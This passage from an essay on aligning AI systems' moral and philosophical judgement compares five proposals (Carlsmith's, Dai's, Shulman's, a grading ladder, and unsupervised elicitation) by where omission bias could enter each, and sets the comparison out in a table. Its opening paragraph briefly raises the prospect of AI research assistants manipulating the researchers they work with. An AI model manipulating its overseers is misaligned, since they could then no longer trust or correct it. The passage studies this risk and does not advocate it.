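The reply to the first objection depends on being able to postpone the hard questions. Carlsmith concedes that the problem of manipulation can't be postponed, because the systems that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. Dai fears that systems could surpass people in most fields while remaining poor at philosophy, and that it would then be too late to stop. Dai later saw one limited way to avoid this: the systems themselves might recognise their weakness and its implications. But Dai did not expect this to happen by default.

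The fifth objection seems to me the hardest to answer. In Dai's view, developers would have to either impose their own philosophical tradition on everybody or have the systems reproduce the whole range of human traditions, mistakes included. Carlsmith's comparison with values shows that his proposal is no worse off than other work on alignment, but it doesn't resolve cases where two groups reflect carefully and still disagree. Another commenter warned against assuming that good reflection means seeking reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together. Carlsmith describes reflective equilibrium only as what philosophers typically do.

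The standard here is the judgement people would reach after reflection, which may differ from what they approve of today. Researchers could check part of this externally by asking a system to predict what a group will think about omissions after a month of reading and discussion, sealing the prediction, and comparing it with the result. A bad prediction would show that the system had misunderstood these people's reflection, whether or not there are moral facts. But the test can't cover questions that people can't understand, and a good prediction shows only that a system can predict people's judgements, not that it will use that ability.

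### What each proposal does about omission bias

The five proposals differ in where an omission bias can enter. It might come from the raters, the pretraining text, or later training.

| Proposal | Where an omission bias could enter or remain | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman's plan | In the systems' initial intuitions, since the tests don't penalise it | Systems with equally good records disagree about omissions |
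| The ladder | In the first graders' view of which premises are weak | Ladders with opposite starting views never converge |
| Dai's test | In the other training method, or in people's sense of what is plausible | People accept weak arguments for omission and reject equally weak ones against it |
| Unsupervised elicitation | In the pretraining text, if a preference for omission makes labels easy to predict | The labels favour omission in matched cases and people retract that preference on reflection |
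| Carlsmith's aim | In the way people reflect, or in a system's idea of it | The system's prediction of their reflective view turns out wrong |

Unsupervised elicitation and Shulman's plan have an advantage if the bias comes mainly from the later stages of training. In Cheung and colleagues' comparison, the version of Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text lacked the strong omission bias of the chat version. ICM works on models of that kind, so it might produce judgements without that bias. Shulman's plan also avoids training on moral ratings. Neither method would have this advantage if the bias were already in the pretraining text, and nobody seems to have tested this by running ICM on matched acts and omissions.

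The ladder is the most exposed to a bias shared by philosophers, because each generation trains on the last one's grades. Dai's proposal limits the damage that raters can do, but leaves open what should train the system in their place. Of the five, only Carlsmith's aim directly targets the difference between what raters choose and what they would endorse on reflection. In the vaccine example, a system that met this aim would recommend vaccinating, because the raters would, by stipulation, abandon their bias on reflection. Real raters might still prefer not to act after a month of reflection, and a moral realist who thought them wrong would then have to rely on one of the other four.
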